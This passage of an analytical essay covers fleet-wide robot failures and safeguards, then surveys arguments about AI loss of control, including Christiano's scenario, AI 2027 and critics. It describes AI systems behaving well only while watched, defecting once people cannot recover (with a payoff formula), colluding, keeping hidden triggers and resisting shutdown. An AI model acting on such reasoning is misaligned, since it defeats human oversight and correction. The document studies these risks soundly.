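The failures so far are easier to contain if only a few robots have the fault. Companies often send new software to a small part of a fleet and wait before they update the rest. Suppose an operator with 10,000 robots installs an update on 1% of them, or 100 robots, for one day. The chance of noticing a fault depends on what triggers it:

| Fault in the update | Chance that it appears in the trial | Result if the operator updates every robot |
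|---|---|---|
| Affects 1 robot in 20 each day | 99.4% | About 500 failures a day |
| Affects 1 robot in 1,000 each day | 9.5% | About 10 failures a day |
| Affects every robot during a blackout that happens about once a year | 0.3% | All 10,000 fail in the next blackout |
| Affects every robot on 31 December | None, unless the trial falls on that day | All 10,000 fail on 31 December |

The first two values come from 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, where q is the chance that one robot fails in a day. Running the trial for 30 days raises the second value to 95%, but raises the chance of meeting the yearly blackout to only about 8%. Adding more robots to a one-day trial doesn't make it more likely to include the blackout or the date, because all the robots run on the same day.

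A fault can stay hidden for years and then affect every unit on the same day. On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's 30 GB Zune music players froze all over the world because their clock software got stuck on the 366th day of the year. The players had been on sale since November 2006, but two years of use hadn't revealed the fault because 2008 was their first leap year. A technician could have found it in minutes by setting one player's clock forward.

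A small trial can also miss faults that matter only when many robots have them. If an update makes each robot request remote assistance ten times as often, a 1% trial raises total requests by just 9%, which the staff may hardly notice. When the whole fleet gets the update, the staff face ten times as many requests, and a queue may form like the one in San Francisco.

Staged updates work best against malfunctions and misjudgements that the update introduces. They also limit a tampered update, unless the intruder controls the update service and can skip the trial stage. They are weaker against misalignment, because a planner may behave well while engineers watch 100 robots but differently once thousands of copies exchange messages.

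If a fault gets through, the robots need a way to recover. Each can keep the previous software version in storage and return to it without a network connection, which would have spared CrowdStrike's customers much of their manual work. But the previous version may have the same date fault, so returning to it won't always help.

### Stopping the whole fleet remotely

A remote stop lets an operator halt every robot with one command. In the earlier example of 10,000 failing robots that injured ten people a minute, stopping them a minute sooner would prevent up to ten injuries. The stop works against all four causes as long as the signal arrives and the robot's hardware can act on it. The receiver should therefore cut the power through the safety controller instead of sending a request to the planner, which a hijacker or a misaligned AI might control.

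Robots that stop only on command can keep running when the network fails. Engineers can instead send a regular "keep going" signal and make each robot stop if it doesn't receive one for a set time. The fleet then stops whenever the signal is lost for too long, even if nothing else is wrong. A lost connection may have caused such a stop in Wuhan.

The waiting time is a compromise between needless stops and injuries. If the network dropped out for more than ten seconds once a month, and for more than five minutes once in five years, a ten-second limit would cause about 60 needless fleet-wide stops in five years, while a five-minute limit would cause one. But if the robots became dangerous during an outage, a five-minute limit could allow up to 50 injuries before they stopped.

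A remote stop is also a single point of failure, because anyone who steals its key can stop the whole fleet and demand a ransom. If the operator splits 10,000 robots into 20 equal groups with separate keys, one stolen key can stop only 500. Requiring two people to approve each stop would make misuse harder, but a two-minute wait for the second person could allow up to 20 injuries in a real emergency. It seems wiser to let one person stop the fleet and require two to restart it, since people may be under or between the machines by then.

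### Using different software as a backup

All these protections would be more reliable if the backup didn't share the faults of the system it backs up. Engineers have long hoped to prevent shared faults by having separate teams write programs for the same task. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of that idea. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs for an imaginary missile defence system. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran them all on one million more.

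Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right in more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. In two of those tests, eight programs failed at once. Later analysis showed that some programmers had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that happened to cause failures on the same unusual inputs.

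Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a theory the year before that explains such results. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. If two teams work independently, the chance that both their programs fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over all inputs and Var is the variance. Independent failures would give only the first term, (E[θ])². The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.1%, so independence predicts a double failure once in a million inputs. The real rate is 1% times 10% times 10%, or once in 10,000.

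Advocates of the method objected that the students hadn't followed a proper industrial procedure. Diversity still helped in the experiment, where groups of three programs that decided by majority vote failed many times less often, on average, than single programs did. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to teams that have to use different methods. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, joint failures can be even rarer than they would be if the programs failed independently. Airbus uses different processors and separately written software in the flight computers of its A320.

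A robot company could also install one program in half of its fleet and an unrelated program in the other half. In the earlier example with a 1% beta factor, all 10,000 robots fail together about once in 2,700 years. With two equally reliable programs, 5,000 robots fail together about once in 1,350 years. The average harm is the same, but the worst accident is half as large. The company would have to test and maintain two programs, each with half as much operating experience. Using two programs helps against malfunctions, misjudgements and hijackings that exploit a flaw in one of them. It does little against a stolen key that works on both, or against training methods that leave two AI models with the same unwanted aim.

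### Do AI safety techniques fail together?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) studies this problem for techniques meant to prevent misalignment. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail under the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and using ten gives no more protection than using one.

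Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that could defeat them. These include sudden jumps in ability, models that pretend to be aligned, AI systems that collude with each other, and tasks whose results are as hard to check as to produce. They found that the three cheapest techniques share almost all their weaknesses:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training strengthens the behaviour they prefer.
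- In the version with AI feedback, another model gives the ratings according to written rules.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

All three depend on someone recognising good behaviour, and could fail if a model pretended to be aligned. Training also has to carry over to new situations, and six of the seven techniques are vulnerable if it carries over in a dangerous way.

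AI debate and representation engineering have different weaknesses, so they could complement each other. In a debate, two systems argue before a human judge. This could expose a deceptive model, but it fails if the two systems collude. Representation engineering alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Collusion doesn't affect it, but a model that learned to deceive early in training might defeat it. In theory, the proposals with the fewest weaknesses are a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and a method in which people break hard tasks into simple parts. Both would probably reduce performance or require a lot of labour, so companies have little reason to adopt them.

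Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis "highly exploratory". They judged each combination of techniques by reasoning and from earlier studies, and did not measure how often the techniques fail together. Two techniques that share a weakness may not fail at the same moment. Still, the main finding is plausible, because the three cheap techniques rely on similar training and similar judgements. Dung and Mai also cite an experiment in which several standard techniques together failed to remove a hidden trigger from a language model. A robot with a planted trigger would have the same problem. Neither the analysis nor the experiment was about robots, which can have protections that a chatbot lacks, such as a separate safety controller.

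### What the rules require in late 2026

No major civilian rule on robots or driverless cars appears to require a test in which the same fault affects a whole fleet at once. Most rules cover the design of one machine or the procedures of one company. California's robotaxi rules come closest to treating a fleet as a single hazard.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Its two parts cover the robot and its installation in a workplace, but not the risks of a robot moving from place to place, according to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body. The new edition includes guidance on robots that share space with people and addresses cyberattacks that could affect safety. It doesn't address the risk of many customers installing the same faulty update.

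A planned standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover legged and other robots that ISO says "could become unstable in the absence of power". Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, and publication is expected by mid-2028. The standard is now a committee draft and applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover humanoids in homes. Agility's chief executive said in OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO* that, for now, humanoids have to work in enclosed areas that keep people away.

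From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will legally require makers to protect safety-related control systems against tampering and to have an outside body assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines will also need a function that lets a supervisor stop them remotely. These rules cover several of the protections above, but an assessor can approve a machine without examining how thousands of them would behave together.

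California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must test first with a safety driver and then without one. Companies testing light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each phase. Fifty cars driving 150 miles a day would finish a phase in about a week, which is enough to reveal common faults but not one that appears only on a particular date or during a blackout that happens once a year. Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that their hardware, software and operations are safe.

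Other parts of the Californian rules do apply to fleets. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, and companies must report vehicles that become immobilised. Local emergency officials can close an area, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. These emergency provisions have applied since 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. They should help firefighters, but they depend on the same connection between company and cars that can fail in an emergency. A forged message could also clear cars from streets where people need them. Remote assistants need a driver's licence but not the special permit required for staff who drive the cars remotely, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

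China issued its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated driving in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Manufacturers will have to carry out simulation, field and road tests and manage safety throughout a vehicle's life, according to People's Daily's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The rules also require a way to override and deactivate the system, as The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance. A separate Chinese standard on software updates has applied to new vehicle types since July 2026. It requires makers to have a system for managing updates and to carry out tests on the vehicle.

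The Chinese standard closely follows a global UN regulation from June 2026, which requires audited safety management and monitoring of cars once they are on the road, according to UN News (2026). The UN rules rely more on these measures than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. Monitoring could help regulators recognise that scattered incidents, such as the failures to stop for school buses, have a common cause. An auditor could also ask how a company phases in its updates or what its cars do when a server fails, but nobody has to check the answer by staging a fleet-wide failure.

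Shanghai's rules for driverless test and demonstration vehicles, published in November, set a minimum number of remote staff. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, describes a default of one remote safety officer per car, which the authorities can relax to one for every three. Companies must also send someone to a stalled driverless car within 15 minutes. A company with ten roadside crews could do that if ten cars stopped at once. If 100 cars stopped at once and each visit took half an hour, the last ten would wait four and a half hours for a crew to set out.

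## Could such failures go beyond recovery?

In every case so far, people regained control. Technicians repaired the computers that CrowdStrike had crashed, regulators grounded the 737 MAX, and Baidu's robotaxis returned to Wuhan after four months. Some researchers fear failures that nobody could undo. How plausible such failures are depends on the size of the harm, because very different things would have to happen to cause a fleet accident with many casualties, a breakdown of services that depend on automation, or a permanent loss of human control.

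A fleet accident requires many machines that can hurt people, a trigger that reaches them all at once, and a delay before anyone stops them. Cars are the most likely source. The hijacking example assumed that 5% of the cars were moving and that one in 50 of the moving cars killed somebody. Tesla has sold more than 8 million cars, and nearly all of them take over-the-air updates. At the same invented rates, a fault in all of them at once would kill about 8,000 people. Most drivers could still brake, so the real number would probably be much lower. Even after 8,000 deaths, the country could take the cars off the road and investigate.

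A breakdown of services can happen without any dangerous machines, because the harm comes from work that stops. Suppose a city has enough food for three days when its automated warehouses fail, and people working by hand can still deliver a share m of the normal supply. The food then lasts

3 / (1 − m)

days. If people can deliver 90% of the supply, it lasts 30 days. At 50% it lasts six days, and at 10% just over three. If the repair takes ten days, the first city barely notices and the other two go hungry. What matters is how much of the work people can still do themselves, and this can shrink over the years as companies sell their old trucks and workers lose their skills.

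Recovery also takes longer when repairs depend on the services that have failed. On 28 April 2025 a cascade of voltage problems cut off power in almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Power stations normally need electricity to start, so the grid operators used hydroelectric plants that can start without it, along with supplies from France and Morocco. They had restored most power by the next morning. If the neighbouring grids had failed too, recovery would have taken longer.

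A loss of control would be permanent only if something kept resisting correction. A broken robot or a faulty update doesn't resist being repaired or replaced. People would have to be unable to switch the systems off or do without them, and the systems would have to be able to keep running without human help. Malfunctions and misjudgements can't create this situation by themselves, but misaligned AI might, which is why arguments about unrecoverable failure focus on it.

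### How many robots could take part

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Most are arms fixed to the floor, so they can't move around to reach people.

Most robots that move around are nearly harmless. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts 2025 sales of consumer robots, mainly household machines such as vacuum cleaners, at almost 34.2 million, compared with almost 250,000 professional service robots. Nearly half of the professional robots carry goods, and some of those are heavy enough to crush a foot or cause a worse injury. The figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the real totals are higher.

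Only about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025, or one for every 1.2 million people on Earth. The federation counts those above 140 cm, which leaves out Unitree's popular G1. TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026) adds that the figure excludes consumer and military models. Many of the 7,000 do no productive work yet, because laboratories and companies bought them to collect training data. Carmakers usually test a few at a time, sometimes dozens. Many humanoids still need a person to steer them remotely, so they could hardly operate without people.

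Robotaxis are more dangerous than humanoids because they are heavier and faster. Waymo has roughly 4,000 robotaxis, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Semafor based on unnamed sources. Pony AI had 2,768 at the end of September, according to its quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had more than 2,300 a month later, according to 东方财富网's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026).

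According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), Baidu's Apollo Go fleet drove about 34 million km from July to September, or some 370,000 km a day. Baidu's results don't give the number of cars, but if each covered 200 km a day, that distance would take about 1,850. The four companies would then have about 11,000 robotaxis between them, running four different sets of driving software.

Drones are the exception to these small numbers. Nobody has a reliable world total, but Ukraine's government says the country's manufacturers built more than 2 million in 2024. Many of them carry explosives, so they are by far the most numerous machines that can both travel and kill. Most need a pilot, at least to choose the target. An attack drone usually destroys itself in its first successful attack, so an army of them needs a constant supply of new ones.

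### How long they would run without people

Batteries set the shortest limit. These are typical values, and cold weather or heavy loads reduce them:

| Machine | Time on one charge | Can it travel to people? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | No battery, stops when the mains power fails | No |
| Full-size humanoid | About two to five hours | Yes, slowly and mostly on easy ground |
| Robotaxi | About a day of city driving | Yes, on roads |
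| Small attack drone | About 10 to 30 minutes | Yes, within several kilometres |

Robots are becoming less dependent on people for charging. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid that changes its own battery. It still needs a charging station and a working power grid, which people run.

Repairs are harder to automate. The underwater robot Sentry ended 24 missions early in about 5,400 hours of diving, or one every 225 hours. If 10,000 robots worked around the clock, broke down at that rate and were never repaired, half would be out of action in six and a half days, and about 400 would still be working after a month. If they were ten times as reliable, more than 7,000 would last the month, but only about 200 would last a year.

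These figures are probably too pessimistic, since some of Sentry's missions ended early over problems that wouldn't permanently disable a robot. Factory arms last many years, but they get regular maintenance and spare parts. Even so, old ones constantly need replacing. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, while the number in operation rose by only about 410,000, so nearly 200,000 older ones must have dropped out of the count.

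To last for decades without people, robots would have to make their own replacements, including the motors, bearings, batteries and chips, the factories that produce these parts, and the mines and power stations that supply them. No existing group of robots comes close to doing this. An AI system that killed or drove away the people who maintain its computers would therefore soon stop working. This is a strong argument against a permanent robot takeover in the next few years.

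It is weaker over several decades, because the number of robots is growing. The International Federation of Robotics expects factories to install 806,000 industrial robots in 2029, about a third more than in 2025. Stumpf reports that Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, five times as many as in October 2026. Bank of America expects companies to ship about 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to TechCentral.ie. The 2026 figure would be 13 times the federation's count of humanoids for 2025.

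Morgan Stanley, another investment bank, projected in 2025 that the world could have a billion humanoids by 2050. Growing from 7,000 to a billion by then would take about 17 doublings, or one about every year and a half. At the recent pace of industrial robots, which took almost seven years to double, it would take more than a century. New products often grow faster than established ones, so the bank's figure isn't absurd. But the bank earns money when clients trade shares, and its projection depends on humanoids becoming useful and cheap. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body that also has an interest in optimism, still sees no strong business case for them, particularly in industry.

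### Christiano's argument

In 2019 Paul Christiano described a loss of control that begins with useful AI systems gradually taking over more of the work of companies, police forces, governments and armies, rather than with robots attacking people. People judge these systems by results they can easily measure, such as profits or reported crime, because the systems become too complicated to follow in detail. The systems also become harder to correct as people rely on other automated systems to check whether the measurements are still meaningful.

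Developers train huge numbers of AI models and keep those that score well. Christiano thinks some may come to seek influence, meaning power in a broad sense, including control of armed forces. Such a model would do well in training if it understood its situation, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Developers therefore couldn't distinguish it by its scores alone from a model that simply does what they want. Christiano doesn't claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking models, but he thinks it very plausible that they would appear by default.

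Small failures happen from time to time. An automated company might run off with its customers' money, for example, and people would respond by fixing or replacing it. If they are good at catching small failures, they may never experience a medium-sized one that persuades them to depend less on automation. At some point, society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure.

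Then a shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, puts some systems in situations unlike their training, and they fail. This starts a cascading failure across the whole society, in which failing systems disturb the systems around them, causing those to fail too, and frightened people make things worse.

The systems that seek influence have cooperated until now because people could replace any that didn't. Once recovery is impossible, they no longer have that reason to cooperate, and they try to gain as much control as they can over whatever comes next. When the crisis ends, people are left with powerful systems that they can't remove.

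A simple calculation, which is not Christiano's, shows why the change could be sudden. Let C be the influence a system can expect if it goes on cooperating, G the influence it gains if it breaks away and people can't recover, and q the chance that they can't. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, breaking away pays when

q × G > C

If G is five times C, the system cooperates as long as q is below 20%. It would behave just as well at 19% as at 1%, so years of good behaviour wouldn't show how close q was to the limit.

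One reader of Christiano's argument doubted that training would produce such systems. The reader pointed to an experiment with a boat-racing game, in which an AI agent learned to go round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. An agent seeking influence, the reader argued, would have finished the race to keep its developers happy. Christiano answered that he was mainly worried that training would select for influence-seeking itself, much as evolution selects for organisms that spread. He was less worried about systems that seek influence to achieve a goal somebody gave them. The experiment is weak evidence either way, because the agent had no model of its developers and nothing to gain from pleasing them.

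Christiano said that in his median scenario people solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe, and that any precise story of how a catastrophe would happen is bound to be unlikely.

### Robot armies and warlords

Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from AI, objected that the account obscured how the scenario ends. Readers could conclude that no robot armies were involved, and one journalist had summarized the result as human irrelevance. Shulman argued that if AI systems end up controlling society against people's wishes, they must also control enough military force to stop people from taking it back, and that by then nearly every effective army would be robotic.

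Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the second half of his story. He had said little about them because he thought control would be lost earlier. AI systems could succeed long before they were able to beat a united humanity in open war, since humanity is rarely united and there are easier ways to win. A general might give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. An open takeover could follow within about a year, but by then people would have missed their chance to prevent it.

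They mostly disagreed about emphasis, but the order of events matters to anyone looking for warning signs. If Christiano is right, counting armed robots would reveal the danger too late, and it would be better to track how many essential jobs people can no longer do without AI. Shulman also thought a takeover could partly succeed, with AI systems controlling the United States and China, for example, while Japan's robots still obeyed people. Such a loss of control could be permanent in some countries without being global.

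Another reader questioned whether a takeover needs robots at all, because AI systems could persuade people to fight for them. This seriously weakens any reassurance based on the small number of humanoids. The need for batteries and spare parts limits what machines can do alone, but that limit matters much less if millions of people keep charging and repairing them, whether for pay or out of fear.

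Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted the step in which the systems stop cooperating. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another and make society more stable. In the formula, a system that already has a lot of influence might gain only a quarter more by breaking away. It should then cooperate until the chance that people can't recover exceeds 80%.

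Ngo compared the scenario with a "world leader failure", in which every head of government stages a coup at the same time. The world might never recover from that, but it isn't likely, because the leaders have no way to coordinate. He thought coordination would be difficult for AI systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

Wei Dai replied that such failures don't need strong coordination, and gave China's warlord era as an example. After President Yuan Shikai died in 1916, military commanders across the country took control of their own regions without a common plan. Each could see that the central government was weak and that other commanders were ignoring it, which made it safer and more profitable to do the same. Dai thought today's leaders don't all stage coups mainly because they wouldn't gain much from one.

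The example is a fairly good answer to Ngo's point about coordination, but it is poor evidence that such a failure would be permanent. The Nationalists had nominally reunified China by 1928, after years of war. The warlords also had local soldiers, food and taxes, so they could survive without the central government. An AI system that depends on chips from one country and electricity from another could not break away so easily.

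Ngo later reread Christiano's argument and became more sceptical, because he found it too vague. Christiano doesn't explain what the failing systems do, or how to tell whether society can recover from a shock. Would AI systems have to control the army, or only the power grid and the water supply? How closely would they have to cooperate to stop people from disabling them one at a time? I think this is the best objection to the argument. Christiano can reasonably reply that nobody can predict the details, but without some of them it is hard to say what evidence would count against him.

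The food example suggests that a service breakdown becomes unrecoverable if repairs take longer than people can survive on their stocks and manual work. An army that controls no food or power supplies could be less dangerous in this respect than a logistics company that controls both. The amount of automation needed for such a breakdown would differ from country to country, and nobody appears to have measured it.

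### Which steps have evidence

Seven years later, some of the steps in Christiano's argument have support and others have almost none:

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Society comes to depend on automated systems | CrowdStrike's faulty file disrupted airlines and hospitals | People can no longer do essential work without AI |
| Training produces systems that seek influence | AI agents have cheated and broken rules to earn rewards | They have a lasting aim of gaining influence and hide it for years |
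| A shock makes many systems fail together | The San Francisco blackout stopped hundreds of robotaxis | Failures spread through many industries too quickly for people to contain them |
| Systems stop cooperating once recovery is impossible | None outside thought experiments | The whole step |
| People can't remove them afterwards | None | The whole step |

The evidence on training has changed the most. Many robots learn by imitation, which gives them little reason to seek anything, but robotaxis now rely on imitation less than they used to. Pony AI says it now trains its driving software further by trial and error in simulation, so that the software can improve on human driving. This shows only that reward-based training has reached robots on public roads. Training a system to drive well doesn't train it to seek power, and such a system has few ways to gain any.

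The Hugging Face incident supports the claim that misaligned systems can act together, but it doesn't show that they would wait until people were helpless.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives the broadest expert assessment. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, prepared it with the support of over 30 countries. They concluded that current AI systems lack the abilities needed for an irreversible loss of control, although the systems are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They also noted that models are increasingly able to tell a test from real use. This makes it easier for a system to behave well only while developers are watching, as the argument requires. Experts disagree widely about how likely an irreversible loss of control is. The report appeared in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face incident, so its assessment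 of current abilities may already be slightly out of date.

### Scenarios with a robot economy

Some later scenarios take the physical constraints more seriously than Christiano's original account did. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In its darker ending, AI systems earn the trust of the American and Chinese governments, which let them build robots in special economic zones with few regulations. The AI systems wait until the robots can keep the economy running, then kill most of humanity with biological weapons and use drones to hunt down the survivors.

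Robots are essential in this scenario, but mainly as workers that let the AI systems survive without people. Germs do most of the killing. The scenario also has no cascade of failures. Nothing breaks down, and the robot economy looks like a great success, until the AI systems decide to act. The scenario therefore supports Shulman's view that physical power matters in the end, and Christiano's view that people lose control well before anyone uses that power.

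The scenario's weakest physical assumption is how quickly factories could be converted. It cites the American car factories that switched to making aircraft and tanks within a few years during the Second World War, and assumes that superhuman AI would organise a similar change even better. That is possible, but the wartime factories had millions of experienced workers and designs that already worked, whereas no humanoid can yet replace an electrician. Because the scenario is fictional, it can show that its events are consistent with one another, but not that they are likely.

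In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, described a slower start. In the first stage of what they call an "industrial explosion", AI systems direct human workers, who can quickly become more productive with expert instructions. Robots replace the workers only later, when factories can run and reproduce without human labour. If this is right, AI could direct much of the economy while robots were still scarce. People would have more time to notice a problem, and workers could stop the process by refusing to work. But they would have to agree to do so while the AI was making many of them richer.

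Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in another 2025 paper that people could lose control without any AI system planning it, a process they called "gradual disempowerment". Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did most of this work, institutions would have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to make them. This resembles the first half of Christiano's argument, in which people slowly lose their influence over decisions without any dramatic event.

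Some historical evidence supports this, since governments that get most of their revenue from oil often depend less on their citizens' consent. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. No one knows how many robots such a change would require. It would be far more than 7,000 humanoids, but perhaps fewer than a billion, since software alone can replace office workers.

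## Do stories of robot uprisings help or mislead?

Stories of machines turning on people are much older than *AI 2027*, and sceptics often say the fear of an uprising comes from fiction rather than from anything engineers have seen. The uprisings in the best-known stories have quite different causes, some more realistic than others.

### What goes wrong in the stories

Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), taking it from *robota*, the Czech word for forced labour. His robots are artificial people made of flesh-like material, and a factory sells them in huge numbers as workers. A visitor named Helena pities them and persuades one of the factory's scientists to make some of them more like humans. These robots come to hate serving people. Governments have meanwhile armed others as soldiers, and the robots kill everyone except one builder. The factory's manager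 had planned to make robots with different languages in each country so that they couldn't unite, much as an operator might install different software in each half of a fleet, but they revolt before he can do it. The robots' victory doesn't last, because Helena has burned the only instructions for making new ones. They can't replace the robots they lose, just as a real fleet can't be kept running without spare parts.

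The cause of the uprising in *R.U.R.* is closest to misalignment, since a design change gives the robots aims their owners didn't intend. Isaac Asimov was tired of that plot and wrote about robots as products with built-in safety rules. Under his Three Laws, a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders unless that breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others.

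In "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury casually send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. The pool is dangerous to Speedy, and his makers have strengthened his self-protection because he was expensive. The order draws him in, the danger drives him back, and he runs in circles where the two balance. Asimov gives no formula, but suppose the order pulls with a constant strength A and the danger pushes back with a strength B/r² at a distance r from the pool. Speedy then gets no closer than

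r = √(B / A)

If his makers quadruple B, he circles twice as far out. As with the forklift in the bottling plant, the bad result comes from rules applied in a situation their designers hadn't foreseen, not from a breakdown or a hack. One of the engineers solves the problem by putting himself in danger, so that the first law overrides the other two.

In *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence network called Skynet starts a nuclear war. The 1991 sequel explains why more clearly. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the counterattack will kill them. Apart from the self-awareness, this resembles the argument that a system can defend itself simply because being stopped interferes with its aim.

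None of these plots starts with a worn valve, a stolen password or a faulty update. They concentrate on misalignment and conflicting rules, and they add several things that the real cases lack:

- Čapek's robots resent their masters. MCAS had no attitude towards the pilots it fought, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly wanted a passing score.
- The revolt has a single starting moment. A bad update could give a real failure one too, but Waymo's school-bus fault appeared car by car, and in Paul Christiano's scenario people lose control gradually.
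- The enemy has a human shape, which suits actors. Cars and drones are far more numerous than humanoids and can do more harm.
- People get a fair fight. Today's humanoids would run out of battery within hours, while a system capable of defeating humanity would have no reason to offer a long war with a chance of victory.

### The sceptics' case

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote in 2014 that it was "a mistake to be worrying about us developing malevolent AI" in the next few hundred years. In a 2017 essay he explained how people misjudge machines. We can assume that someone who describes a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies, but a program that produced the same caption in 2017 had no such knowledge. Brooks also complained that films show one invention arriving in an otherwise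 unchanged world, whereas real societies adapt to a technology as it develops.

The Frisbee example is dated, because current models can easily answer such questions. Brooks's point still holds for robots' bodies, since a humanoid that can do a backflip may be unable to fasten a button. Even so, in 2025 he advised people to stay at least three metres away from full-size walking humanoids, because of the energy they release in a fall. In January 2026 he predicted that robot hands would stay far behind human ones for at least another decade, and that walking humanoids would remain too unsafe to work close to people without new kinds of mechanics.

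In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of Baidu, made the most famous comparison, likening worry about killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has landed. He argued that researchers have limited time, and a remote danger can distract them from present ones, such as lost jobs. In early 2026 Ng was still criticising exaggerated claims about human-level AI, and proposed a stricter test for it.

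Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disputes the motive that these stories give robots. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that intelligence doesn't produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do". Humans seek power because they evolved in groups where status helped them to survive and have children. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating others. AI systems didn't evolve in such groups, so on this view they would want to dominate only if somebody built in that drive. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that develops AI that learns how the physical world behaves, and he has long proposed that such systems should plan their actions within fixed safety limits.

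The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and safety-critical ones are especially cautious. They argue that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gave it power over important ones, so a machine that caused disasters by taking instructions too literally would fail long before it got that power. They treat deceptive AI as an engineering problem, to be managed with monitoring, limited permissions and other ordinary precautions, and they would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than prepare for one imagined catastrophe. By 2026, neither they nor Brooks, Ng or LeCun appeared to have changed their views.

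### Replies to the sceptics

The main reply predates *The Terminator*. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that before starting a machine that acts too fast for people to interfere, we should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His favourite piece of fiction was the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop, although the broom isn't angry with anyone.

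Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program Wiener had used as an example, replied in the same journal that a machine "does not possess a will" and that it puts out only what people put in. This doesn't really contradict Wiener, because the sorcerer's apprentice gets into trouble when the broom does exactly what he told it to do.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, developed Wiener's point into an answer to LeCun. He wrote in 2014 that the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A machine that makes good decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective is dangerous even if it has no wish to dominate. In an online debate with LeCun in 2019, Russell described a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot can disable that person by pressing a button, its best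 plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button.

LeCun replied that once the coffee has arrived, the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself. He added that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that they could add more safeguards when they saw bad behaviour. This is a fair criticism of the toy example but less convincing as a forecast, because Boeing's engineers weren't foolish and still misjudged a much simpler system. Safeguards added after bad behaviour also come too late for the people it has already hurt.

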